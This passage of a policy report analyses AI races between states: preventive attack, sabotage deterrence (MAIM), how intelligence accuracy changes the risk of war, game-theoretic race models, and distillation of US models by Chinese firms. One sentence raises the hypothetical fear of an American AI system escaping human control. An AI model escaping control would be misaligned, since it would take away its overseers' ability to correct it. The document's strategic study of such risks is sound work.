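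Intelligence about AI also goes out of date faster. The American estimate of the date of the first Soviet nuclear test was off by four years. In AI, an error of even one year would be larger than any of the lags in the table above. In Bas and Coe's model, a report that a programme is still at an early stage means the observer can stop worrying for a while. A similar report about an AI laboratory might be reassuring for only a few months.

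### AI as a tool for analysts

AI can help analysts search more images, translate more documents and compare sources that no team could read in full. This helps with tracking AI programmes because much of the evidence is public but scattered. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that existing lists of data centres vary in completeness and accuracy, so an automated search of satellite images could provide an independent check.

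False alarms limit what such a search can do alone. Suppose a program scans a million buildings, 20 of which are secret data centres. It finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one ordinary building in a thousand. It will report 18 real sites and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms will be right. Cutting the false alarm rate to one in ten thousand would raise that share to about 15 per cent. Analysts would still need power records, permits or human sources to tell the real sites from the false ones.

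The target can use AI too, for example to write convincing job advertisements and technical papers for a project that doesn't exist. A chiller or a power line is more expensive to fake, so AI forgeries may make physical evidence relatively more valuable. But physical evidence mostly shows scale, and the hardest questions are about capability and intent.

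## Would a government that saw its rival nearing a decisive AI lead attack?

Despite these gaps in its knowledge, a government might conclude that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead, meaning an AI advantage large enough to overpower other states or dictate terms to them. According to the bargaining models, it would then have strong reasons to attack before the rival gains that lead. Open war still looks unlikely, mainly because the most likely rivals have nuclear weapons, but covert sabotage seems more plausible. Some writers hope the threat of sabotage will deter anyone from seeking such a lead.

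Much of this debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a broad range of tasks, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would be far better than people at nearly all of them.

### Why the danger could be serious

A small lead could become decisive if AI starts to do AI research. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes how better AI would then speed up work on still better AI. The leading country could use its advantage to interfere with its rivals' programmes while it built economic and later military strength.

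A decisive lead would also make the commitment problem worse, because nobody would be able to punish the leader for breaking its word. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do in advance that would bind it once it had such a lead. He considers building AI models that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block attempts to create a model without this safeguard, but he thinks Washington may be reluctant to accept such a strict limit. China would also have to fear an American system that escaped human control, and no American promise could remove that fear.

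The length of the lead matters as well as its size. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100 a year, each would lose 10 by fighting, and A's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.5 this year to 0.1 next year, when B has its lead. If the dispute is over by the end of next year, attacking now is worth 0.5 × 200 − 10 = 90 to A. Peace could be worth as much as 120, so A waits. If the dispute instead lasts for nine years with B in the lead, attacking now is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490 and peace at most 200. A would then attack unless each side would lose more than 155 by fighting. The losses might be smaller than that in a conventional war, but they would be far larger in a nuclear war.

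### Four variables

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask when AGI might tempt states into preventive war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, discusses the version of their work published by RAND, an American research organisation, and quotes the four variables in their framework:

- the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect
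- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, which includes excessive demands from the rival once it is stronger

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever builds it first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that has fallen behind may think it can still catch up.

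A calculation with invented numbers shows how the variables interact. Let b be the chance that the rival really is about to gain a decisive lead, and h the chance that it would use that lead against the observer. L is what the observer would then lose, e is the share of that loss an attack would avert, and c is the cost of attacking. The observer gains by attacking if

b × h × e × L > c.

If L is 100, h is 0.8, e is 0.5 and c is 20, the observer attacks when b is above 0.5.

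| Change to the example | Observer attacks if b is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.5 |
| The rival's lead would cost the observer 200 | 0.25 |
| AI spreads slowly, so the lead would cost it only 40 | Never attacks |
| The rival is less likely to use its lead (h = 0.5) | 0.8 |
| An attack averts less of the loss (e = 0.3) | 0.83 |
| An attack costs only 10 | 0.25 |
| An attack adds a 1% risk of a nuclear war costing 1,000 | 0.75 |
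| An attack adds a 3% risk of the same nuclear war | Never attacks |

Burdette and Demelash judge that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is surprising, because we might expect the attack to come from the state that is falling behind.

One possible reason is that a state with AGI would be better able to attack and to defend itself. If attacking would avert 80 per cent of the loss from the end of its monopoly and cause a loss of only 10, it would attack when it saw more than a 16 per cent chance that a rival was about to catch up. Even if the loss from the end of its monopoly were only 50, a 31 per cent chance would be enough. The state that is behind, by contrast, becomes less able to attack as its reasons to do so grow.

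Burdette and Demelash reached their judgement by thinking through three scenarios, since there are no past AGI races to count. They give a low probability only to war. The revised abstract, under the title *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares the two motives for "preventive attacks" rather than for preventive war, but it still describes only war as unlikely. Sabotage short of war could be more common.

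### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such sabotage could keep the peace. It calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even if the other strikes first. Under MAIM, rivals would respond to a state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, which could begin with cyberattacks and go as far as strikes on data centres or their power supplies. A state that expected its bid to fail this way would have little reason to make one. According to the paper, AI powers are already in this position, and governments should make it more stable.

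For MAIM to work, rivals have to see a bid for dominance while they can still stop it, and both sides have to recognise roughly where ordinary progress ends and such a bid begins. Sabotage also has to stop the bid without doing enough damage to start a war. If the target retaliates, the two sides need a way to stop before the conflict grows.

Delaney reduces the argument to three claims about a race led by the United States. First, China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence alone. Second, China will respond with attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months. Third, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He gives the first claim a probability of about 70 per cent, and the second and third about 60 per cent each if the claims before them hold. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. His figures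 also imply probabilities for the other outcomes:

| Outcome under Delaney's estimates | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose nearly all its power | 30% |
| China expects this, but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States does not back down | 17% |

These are one researcher's judgements, and the last outcome need not mean war. But his figures imply that the United States would refuse to back down in two out of five cases where sabotage caused a serious delay. His second claim is also somewhat hard to reconcile with deterrence, because a threat that worked perfectly would never have to be carried out.

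Whether MAIM is desirable is a separate question. Delaney compares three outcomes: a nuclear war that begins with sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and an uninterrupted American race to superintelligence. Choosing among them depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help researchers make AI safe, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by the United States. Someone who thinks that superintelligence built in a hurry will almost certainly be uncontrollable might accept some risk of war to prevent it.

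### Seeing the bid in time

Critics object that a rival's progress may be invisible or too gradual to trigger a response. Delaney's replies draw on the original paper, criticism by researchers at RAND, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and his own Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Hendrycks and Khoja's answer to the critics.

He expects China to watch American AI closely, and doubts that American companies can keep Chinese spies out. He also expects the decisive acceleration to take months or years. China might not notice a much faster acceleration in time, and the United States might never gain a decisive lead from a much slower one.

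But a government that can see a rival's programme may still doubt that it will succeed. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence. China's leaders could dismiss the danger even if their intelligence services reported every training run correctly. Even leaders who took AI seriously would find it much harder to predict what an unprecedented technology will do than to follow its development.

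Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that states can deter the development of superintelligence. A state can't make a clear threat if it doesn't know what it is trying to prevent or which signs would show that a rival is close. MAIM also assumes that a state either has superintelligence or does not, and that a state that has it will quickly put it to military use, but armed forces may take years to adopt a new technology.

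The leader could exploit the lack of a clear line by advancing in small steps. Suppose the full loss of 100 in the earlier calculation comes in ten steps of 10. Even if the observer is certain that a step is coming, stopping that step alone saves it only 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4, while it loses 20 by attacking. An observer that judges each step separately will therefore never attack, although preventing the whole series would save it 40.

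Delaney replies that a country can deter a rival without saying precisely what would trigger a response. NATO has not said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a member state shoots it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would shoot. China could also begin with minor sabotage, which would show the United States where China's limits were.

This reply is only partly convincing. A Russian pilot who is unsure of the limit can visibly turn back, but a company that slows its research has no comparably simple way to show that it has. Lonergan points out that deterrence also requires reassurance, because a state has no reason to comply if it expects punishment anyway. If China can't tell whether the United States has stopped, it can't credibly promise to stop the sabotage.

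### Would sabotage stop the leader?

Sabotage might only delay the leader, but a short delay could close a small gap. Most of the estimates in the previous section put Chinese models between three and eight months behind American ones. A six-month halt in American progress would remove most of that lead if China kept its usual pace.

If AI had already doubled the speed of American research, the same halt would achieve less. A six-month American lead would then represent a year's work for China, which could close only half of it in six months. Delaney also thinks the United States would probably escalate, because China would be sabotaging the American programme while racing ahead with its own. He expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown.

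The leader could try to survive attacks by spreading its computing power across many sites or moving it underground. Delaney answers that computing power is still concentrated in a few places, and that protecting it would take so much time and money that China could catch up. A rival could also tamper with the leader's models, or merely claim to have done so, and the leader might then hesitate to use them for military purposes.

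Deterring the leader is harder than hurting it. If a decisive lead is worth 100 to the leader and trying for it costs 10, sabotage has to stop nine attempts in ten to deter it, as in the earlier nuclear example. Sabotage that stopped only half of them would also have to do 40 worth of damage to the leader's property. Companies will build many of the data centres anyway to serve customers, so trying for a decisive lead may cost little extra, which makes the leader harder to deter. But the commercial value of those data centres also gives the leader a lot to lose if rivals damage them, which makes it easier to deter.

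Lonergan notes that a state may also have to deter the private companies developing the AI, whose interests can differ from their government's. When a company decides how quickly to build, a warning to Washington will work only if Washington can and will restrain the company.

RAND's advice conflicts with MAIM on whether data centres should be easy to attack. Burdette and Demelash want governments to invest in dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, because a rival is less likely to attack if it expects to fail. MAIM depends on the rival expecting an attack to succeed. Delaney lists almost the opposite measures for those who favour MAIM, including building data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and not pursuing the strictest level of cybersecurity.

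In the table above, making attacks less effective reduced the temptation to attack. But hardening data centres takes time, and an observer that sees the work begin may attack before it is finished. Suppose the observer puts the chance of a decisive lead at 60 per cent. An attack that averts half the loss is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 24 to the observer, more than the 20 it would lose by attacking. Once the sites are hard enough for an attack to avert only a fifth of the loss, it is worth less than 10. If the observer is about to lose its only chance to act, it has a strong reason to attack now instead of waiting for better intelligence.

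*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making American AI more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. Such countermeasures reduce what a state would lose by falling behind (L in the calculation), so they weaken its reason to attack. They also don't require the state to know exactly how close its rival is to a decisive lead.

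### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons weaken the case for attack because they make attacking more dangerous and limit what a rival could do with an AI lead. Fearon applies the second point to AGI in his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

Fearon argues that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, even for an attacker with swarms of AI-guided drones, and can resist coercion over its most vital interests. If AI threatened its nuclear forces, the state could disconnect their command systems from outside networks, use decoys or find other ways to deliver its weapons. The attacker could never test a disarming strike under real conditions. Fearon therefore doubts that reaching AGI first would bring the sudden leap in military power that might justify an attack or an intensive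 arms race.

He also objects to arguments that credit AGI with any power the laws of physics allow. If we took these arguments seriously, the only rational policy would be to destroy all such research everywhere at once. Racing to get these powers first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* takes the opposite view, arguing that a large enough AI lead could make a disarming nuclear strike feasible by making surveillance and missile defence much cheaper. The paper is one writer's qualitative analysis of a hypothetical world in the 2030s, and it doesn't settle whether such systems would work. But even this paper estimates that the leading country would need two to five years to turn its AI lead into the ability to carry out such a strike.

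Because of that delay, a state that feared for its nuclear deterrent would not have to attack on the first report of a breakthrough in a rival's laboratory. It could watch for the launch of new satellites and interceptors, which would be harder to hide than a better training method, though the rival might disguise their purpose. It could also strengthen its own nuclear forces instead of attacking or giving in, though Fearon warns that the resulting arms race would have its own dangers.

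Even if Fearon is right about the technology, governments could act on the opposite belief. Mueller, in another of the essays, emphasises that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AGI to do. Nuclear weapons are much less reassuring to a government that expects to lose the use of them, and Brundage warns that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

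### Escalation and unclear attribution

Delaney thinks fear of escalation could stop China from attacking American data centres. Much of the economy and the armed forces may depend on the same sites, so the United States could see an attack as far more serious than China intended. The usual answer is that China could start with cyberattacks and allow time for talks before doing anything worse. Gradual escalation might also convince American leaders that China was serious. They might otherwise suspect a bluff, because China did little after many of its past "final warnings".

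Backing down might look weak even if it were in America's interest, and those who favour confrontation could prevail. Delaney suggests that an American government could avoid this by presenting a slowdown as a response to its own worries about safety.

All this assumes that the United States knows who attacked it and why. Mueller notes that cyberattacks and other sabotage may remain covert, which weakens any threat to punish them. Secrecy may reduce the risk of immediate retaliation, but it makes the sabotage a poor warning, because a target that doesn't know who did the damage can't tell what it is supposed to stop doing. If the saboteur claims responsibility, however, it invites retaliation.

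Secrecy also creates new ways to misjudge a rival. Training runs can fail and equipment can break without sabotage. In a crisis, American officials might blame China for an accident, or for sabotage by Russia. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has little chance of competing otherwise. The United States would also find it harder to know whom to negotiate with if either country could be responsible.

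Lonergan compares the problem with cyber deterrence. The great powers have struggled to deter malicious cyber activity in general, but have had more success deterring specific attacks in particular situations. She expects it to be easier to deter particular military uses of AI than the development of superintelligence. But she allows that threats to data centres, energy supplies and access to advanced chips might influence a rival's decisions.

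Some alternatives rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Brundage would keep the threat of force for extreme cases in which a state breaks well-defined safety and security standards. Such standards would make it clearer what might lead to an attack, but states would first have to agree on them and on how to check compliance.

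### Warnings that come late or turn out to be false

Late intelligence can cause mistaken attacks if a government expects it to be late. Suppose an attack now would avert 90 per cent of the loss from a rival's decisive lead, an attack in six months 50 per cent, and an attack in a year 20 per cent. Later attacks avert less because the rival may have copied its best models to other sites and protected its data centres. As before, the loss is 100, the rival would use its lead with probability 0.8, and an attack costs 20. The government puts the chance that the rival is close to such a lead at 30 per cent.

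Attacking now is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 1.6 to the observer. If it expects to learn the truth in six months, waiting is worth 0.3 × (0.8 × 0.5 × 100 − 20) = 6. The observer therefore waits, and never attacks a rival that turns out not to be close to a decisive lead. If it expects to learn the truth only after a year, an attack at that point would avert a loss of 16, less than the 20 the observer loses by attacking. The observer therefore attacks now, and in seven out of ten attacks the rival is not close to a decisive lead.

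With these numbers, even a 27 per cent chance of learning the truth within six months is enough for the observer to prefer waiting. Getting intelligence modestly faster can therefore prevent an attack, even if the observer learns nothing new today.

False warnings do the most harm when attacking is cheap. Suppose only one rival in ten is close to a decisive lead, and an attack would avert half the loss. Out of 1,000 such situations:

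| Accuracy of the warning | Attacks if each costs 20 | Attacks if each costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 260, of which 180 are mistaken |
| 95% | 140, of which 45 are mistaken | 140, of which 45 are mistaken |

If the observer loses 20 by attacking, it ignores warnings that are only 80 per cent accurate, because the chance of a decisive lead after such a warning is 31 per cent. Better intelligence then leads to attacks that would not otherwise happen. If it loses 10, perhaps because it expects its sabotage to remain secret, it acts on the weaker warnings too, and better intelligence prevents many mistakes. Deniable sabotage that brings the attacker only small losses may be less likely to start a war each time a state uses it, but states would use it on weaker evidence.

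These figures treat the rival's behaviour as fixed, whereas MAIM's supporters hope that good intelligence will stop the rival from bidding for dominance. In Jelnov and colleagues' nuclear model, intelligence had this effect only if its accuracy passed a threshold, which depended on how much the target wanted the bomb. For AI, the threshold could be low or very high. Suppose the rival would get half as much from ordinary AI as from dominance, and a fifth as much if it were attacked by mistake. By their formula, intelligence would have to be right about 62 per cent of the time. If those shares were only 5 and 3 per cent, it would have to be right about 95 per cent of the time. Their model assumes that every attack succeeds, so deterrence by sabotage would probably require more accurate intelligence than this.

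### What leaders would have to believe

No government has ever faced this choice, so the closest evidence comes from exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports the results of a series that RAND ran, called "Day After AGI". Participants' recommendations for the US government depended on how much time they thought it had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it wanted a more aggressive response.

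This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that beliefs about the size and speed of the shift drive the pressure to attack. But people in an exercise don't bear the consequences of their advice, and a more aggressive response isn't necessarily an attack.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks people who advise governments face an uncomfortable choice. Convincing leaders that AI will transform the balance of power may make a preventive attack more likely, but saying little will leave them less prepared when powerful systems arrive. He notes that most people would immediately favour informing leaders, though he doesn't think the argument for it is conclusive.

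Kreps argues that the danger comes mainly from a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that faster progress could be safer if rivals could track it. She assumes that governments can observe things like test results and the scale of training, even if companies keep their methods secret. But better knowledge would not reassure a government that correctly foresaw its own defeat, and faster progress would give that government less time to find an alternative to attack. Kreps expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted in 2025 that AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. A government that accepts Brundage's forecast may feel it has to act on an alarming report before checking it, whereas one that accepts Kreps's would think it had time to check.

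The RAND exercises suggest that haste could also weaken those checks. Participants who favoured a more aggressive response recommended steps that would have required the US government to bypass its usual procedures. Those procedures are slow partly because they let other officials question the evidence, which might reveal that a warning is false.

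## Does knowing a rival's progress make an AI race more dangerous?

A government that neither attacks a rival's AI programme nor reaches an agreement with the rival can still try to finish first. It can go faster by putting less effort into safety. How much less depends partly on how close it thinks the rival is to finishing, so better intelligence can change the risk of an accident even when nobody is considering war.

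### Three levels of knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

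A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here e measures enmity, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2 know neither their own capability nor their rival's, both choose complete safety and each has an even chance of winning. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance to about 0.55, but winning would be worth only 0.9 to it, so its expected payoff would fall slightly, from 0.5 to 0.494.

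If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half its capability. When the rival does this too, a team with capability c and safety s wins with probability c − s. Its expected payoff is s(c − s), which is highest at s = c/2. Weaker teams therefore take more risk than stronger ones.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the stronger team can be sure of staying ahead only if its precautions slow it by no more than its lead. If they slow it more than that, the weaker team could overtake it by dropping almost all its own precautions.

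| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 0.4 | 10% | 0 |
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 25% | 70% |
| 0.5 and 0.2 | 75% | 70% |

Public knowledge makes an uneven race safer and a close race between strong teams much more dangerous. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if both capabilities are public. Public knowledge raises the average because close races are common. It puts the risk above 75 per cent whenever the capability gap is under 0.25, which happens nearly one time in four. With private knowledge, the risk is that high only when both teams' capabilities are below 0.5, which happens one time in 16.

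The formulas give these risks for other races:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 4 | 0 | 8% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0 | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues summarise their result by saying that more knowledge brings more danger, but they acknowledge the exception in the fourth row. When the teams are less hostile and skill matters little, the race is safer if every team's capability is public than if each team has to guess its rivals' capability.

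Ignorance is safest in every row, but governments can hardly choose it now. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could argue that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capability, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Laboratories now test their models constantly, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns.

### When luck also matters

In that model, the smallest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of its structure but let the state with the lower score sometimes win. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is here the mathematical constant. They call m the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.5 wins 73 per cent of the time when m is 2, and 95 per cent of the time when m is 6.

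In the model, disclosure raises the risk only in decisive races. In the main example, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m, the measure of decisiveness, is above about 6, and safer when it is below.

Luck quickly reduces the risk from the close races that make public knowledge of capabilities dangerous. If two equally capable states know they are equal and enmity is 1, each sets its safety at 2/m, or at 1 if m is 2 or less. Without luck, they would give up every precaution. They keep a third of their precautions at m = 6 and all of them at m = 2, where cutting corners no longer raises the chance of winning enough to justify the risk. Luck has less effect when capabilities are private, because most of the risk then comes from weak states, which become careful more slowly as luck increases.

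The first model is the special case in which m is infinite, so the two papers do not contradict each other. For the main example, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49.5 per cent whether knowledge is private or public. Even there, disclosure adds almost no danger when luck plays no part.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low early in a technology's development and rises as the route to success becomes clear. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily on the project. Nobody has measured decisiveness for frontier AI. A government that believes more chips reliably produce better models will treat the race as decisive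 even if it is not.

They also argue that states which know they are far behind tend to develop technology safely, and cite most members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as examples. Their equations support this only partly. With m = 6, enmity of 1 and a known gap of 1, the weaker state sets its safety at just 0.20 and wins 18 per cent of the time. The overall risk of disaster is 19 per cent, but would be zero if luck played no part. The treaty's members mostly chose not to race at all, which the model doesn't allow.

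*Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before learning to control it. In this model too, the laggard's behaviour depends on how hostile the rivals are. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard leaves the risky technology alone until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this model a larger gap between the rivals raises the risk when hostility is high and lowers it when hostility is low.

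### Racing an overestimated rival

All these results assume that states' information is correct. In the first model, with e = 1 and μ = 2, if A has a capability of 1.5 and knows that B's is 0.4, it can keep complete safety and still win. If A wrongly believes that B's capability is 1.4, it cuts its safety to 0.1. A still wins, but its mistake raises the risk of disaster from 0 to 90 per cent.

Underestimating a rival has the opposite effect. If B's capability is 1.4 but A thinks it is 0.4, A keeps complete safety. B, knowing the truth, can win with safety just below 0.9, so the risk is about 10 per cent instead of the 90 per cent if both knew the truth. But A loses the race, so its government would rather overestimate B.

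The best-known race against an overestimated rival is the "missile gap". In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when the US government learned the true size of the Soviet arsenal, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had.

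This is possible, but the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it discovered the mistake. The case also shows a state building more weapons rather than neglecting safety to build them sooner. The atomic bomb is closer to the model, because fear of a German bomb helped to drive the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

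Disclosure can also start a race. The Soviet Union, which the United States had underestimated, demonstrated real progress by launching Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower, who had not been in a hurry, then gave the American satellite programme priority, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months after Sputnik.

Claims about China involve two beliefs, that it is close behind and that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. Ye (2024), in the student paper *On War*, notes that American leaders may have overestimated both China's ability and its desire to build such systems. If so, American rhetoric and restrictions could be causing the race they are meant to help the US win. Most of the evidence that Chinese models trail American ones by roughly three to eight months appeared after Ye wrote. That evidence weakens the case that China lacks the ability, but it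 doesn't show what Chinese leaders want.

A mistake about intent can do as much damage as one about capability. If B's capability is 1.4 but B has decided to keep complete safety, A can do the same and still win. But if A wrongly assumes that B will take no safety precautions, A accepts a 90 per cent risk of disaster that it didn't need to take to win.

### What the results depend on

In both models the winner takes most of the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries choosing between a race and a moratorium, instead treats the size of the winner's advantage as a variable, W. The loser of a race that ends safely gets 1 − W. W is small if the loser can soon copy the technology or still do well with an older version. In that case neither side gains much by cutting corners, whatever it knows about the other.

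Another assumption in the models is that safety work slows a team down. Halving that slowdown has the same effect as doubling μ, which lowers the risk in the public case from 42 to 23 per cent in the second table. Some safety work may even help a team to win, since customers and armed forces have little use for a system that disobeys them. Armstrong and colleagues recommend steering research towards methods where taking risks brings little advantage.

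The third assumption is that a disaster harms everyone, so a careful loser suffers along with a reckless winner. This makes losing worse and gives teams more reason to cut corners. If a disaster instead ruined only the winner and left the loser free to collect the full prize, the risk when nobody knows any capability would fall from 50 to 25 per cent in the first row of the second table. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes the racing that comes from ignoring harm to others from the racing that comes from wanting to win.

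In both models, too, only the winner's precautions affect the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the loser run dangerous tests as well. This raises the risk, partly because each state bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own carelessness.

### Seeing whether a rival slows down

In the models of Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., each side chooses its level of safety only once, so neither can respond to what the other does. In a longer race, knowing about a rival can also make restraint possible, because each side can check that the other is holding back too.

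In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each advance until they decide to stop for good. A disaster would end both firms' profits. When the danger is high enough, each firm would stop if it knew the other would. Neither races for ever if each can see immediately when the other stops, but if they find out slowly enough, endless racing becomes an equilibrium in which disaster is certain.

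However, in one of their examples this happens only if noticing a stop takes, on average, more than 15 times as long as a disaster takes to arrive. Even poor intelligence would be faster than that. Distrust is the larger problem, because a firm may fear that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees.

Faster detection can then make things worse before it makes them better. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If detection is slow, both stopping at once is an equilibrium. If it is somewhat faster, each firm prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it is faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile. With these numbers, this happens only when each firm puts the chance of a willing rival between about 7 and 12 per cent, so it is a weak argument against monitoring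 in general.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances steadily. Both firms can keep to the pace of safety research if each expects that sprinting ahead would make its rival sprint too. But a firm that hides its unreleased AI models can build up a lead before its rival reacts.

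An example with invented annual rates shows how long models can stay hidden before restraint breaks down. A firm's profits grow at 100 per cent when it develops at full speed and shrink at 50 per cent when its rival does. Safety research moves at half of full speed, and firms discount the future at 60 per cent. If disasters arrive at a rate of 0.3 a year whenever the leading model is ahead of safety research, restraint can last only if models stay hidden for no more than about seven months. At a rate of 0.4, the limit is 27 months. Below 0.25, restraint can't last even with complete openness, because the firms don't fear disaster enough to hold back.

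Fudenberg and Koh write about firms but think their results may apply to the United States and China. Their models concern a different kind of knowledge from the earlier ones. Learning that a rival is close can tempt a government to cut corners, but learning that the rival is still holding back gives it one less reason to do so.

There is little evidence about how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants play in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also raised a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

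The experiment did not support the predictions registered in advance. Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after seeing their opponent do so. Being behind also seemed to make them less careful, but that effect was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis.

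This fits the idea that seeing a rival act recklessly encourages recklessness. But every player could see the opponent's moves, so the experiment can't show whether hiding them would have made the race safer. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas in the models a disaster harms both sides.

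## How do chips, models and know-how from outside change the AI contest?

The United States and China, the two leading AI countries, both depend partly on outside resources. Chinese laboratories use American-designed chips when they can get them, and American security agencies accuse the laboratories of copying American models. The United States relies on chips that the company TSMC makes in Taiwan. How fast each country advances can therefore depend on third countries and even on its rival.

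### Help given and help taken

A patron normally intends to help its protégé, but an AI programme can also use others' work without their permission. It can steal a trained model, or copy some of the model's abilities by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

| Form of help | Who agrees to it | Can anyone end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed chips | The seller and its government | Future sales only |
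| Smuggled chips | Often only a middleman | Only by catching the smugglers |
| Rented compute abroad | The data centre's owner | Yes, at once |
| Open-weight models | The developer, for everyone | No |
| Shared research and investment | The researchers or investors | Future work and money only |
| Distillation | Nobody on the supplying side | Partly, by blocking accounts |
| Stolen models | Nobody on the supplying side | No |

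One source of help can serve both sides. An ally that hosts American data centres adds land and electricity to the American effort, but may also rent computing power to Chinese companies. Anyone, including an American laboratory, can download a Chinese open-weight model.

### The September advisory on distillation

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies have extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies call this the core of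 the companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it, which is a weaker charge than ordering it.

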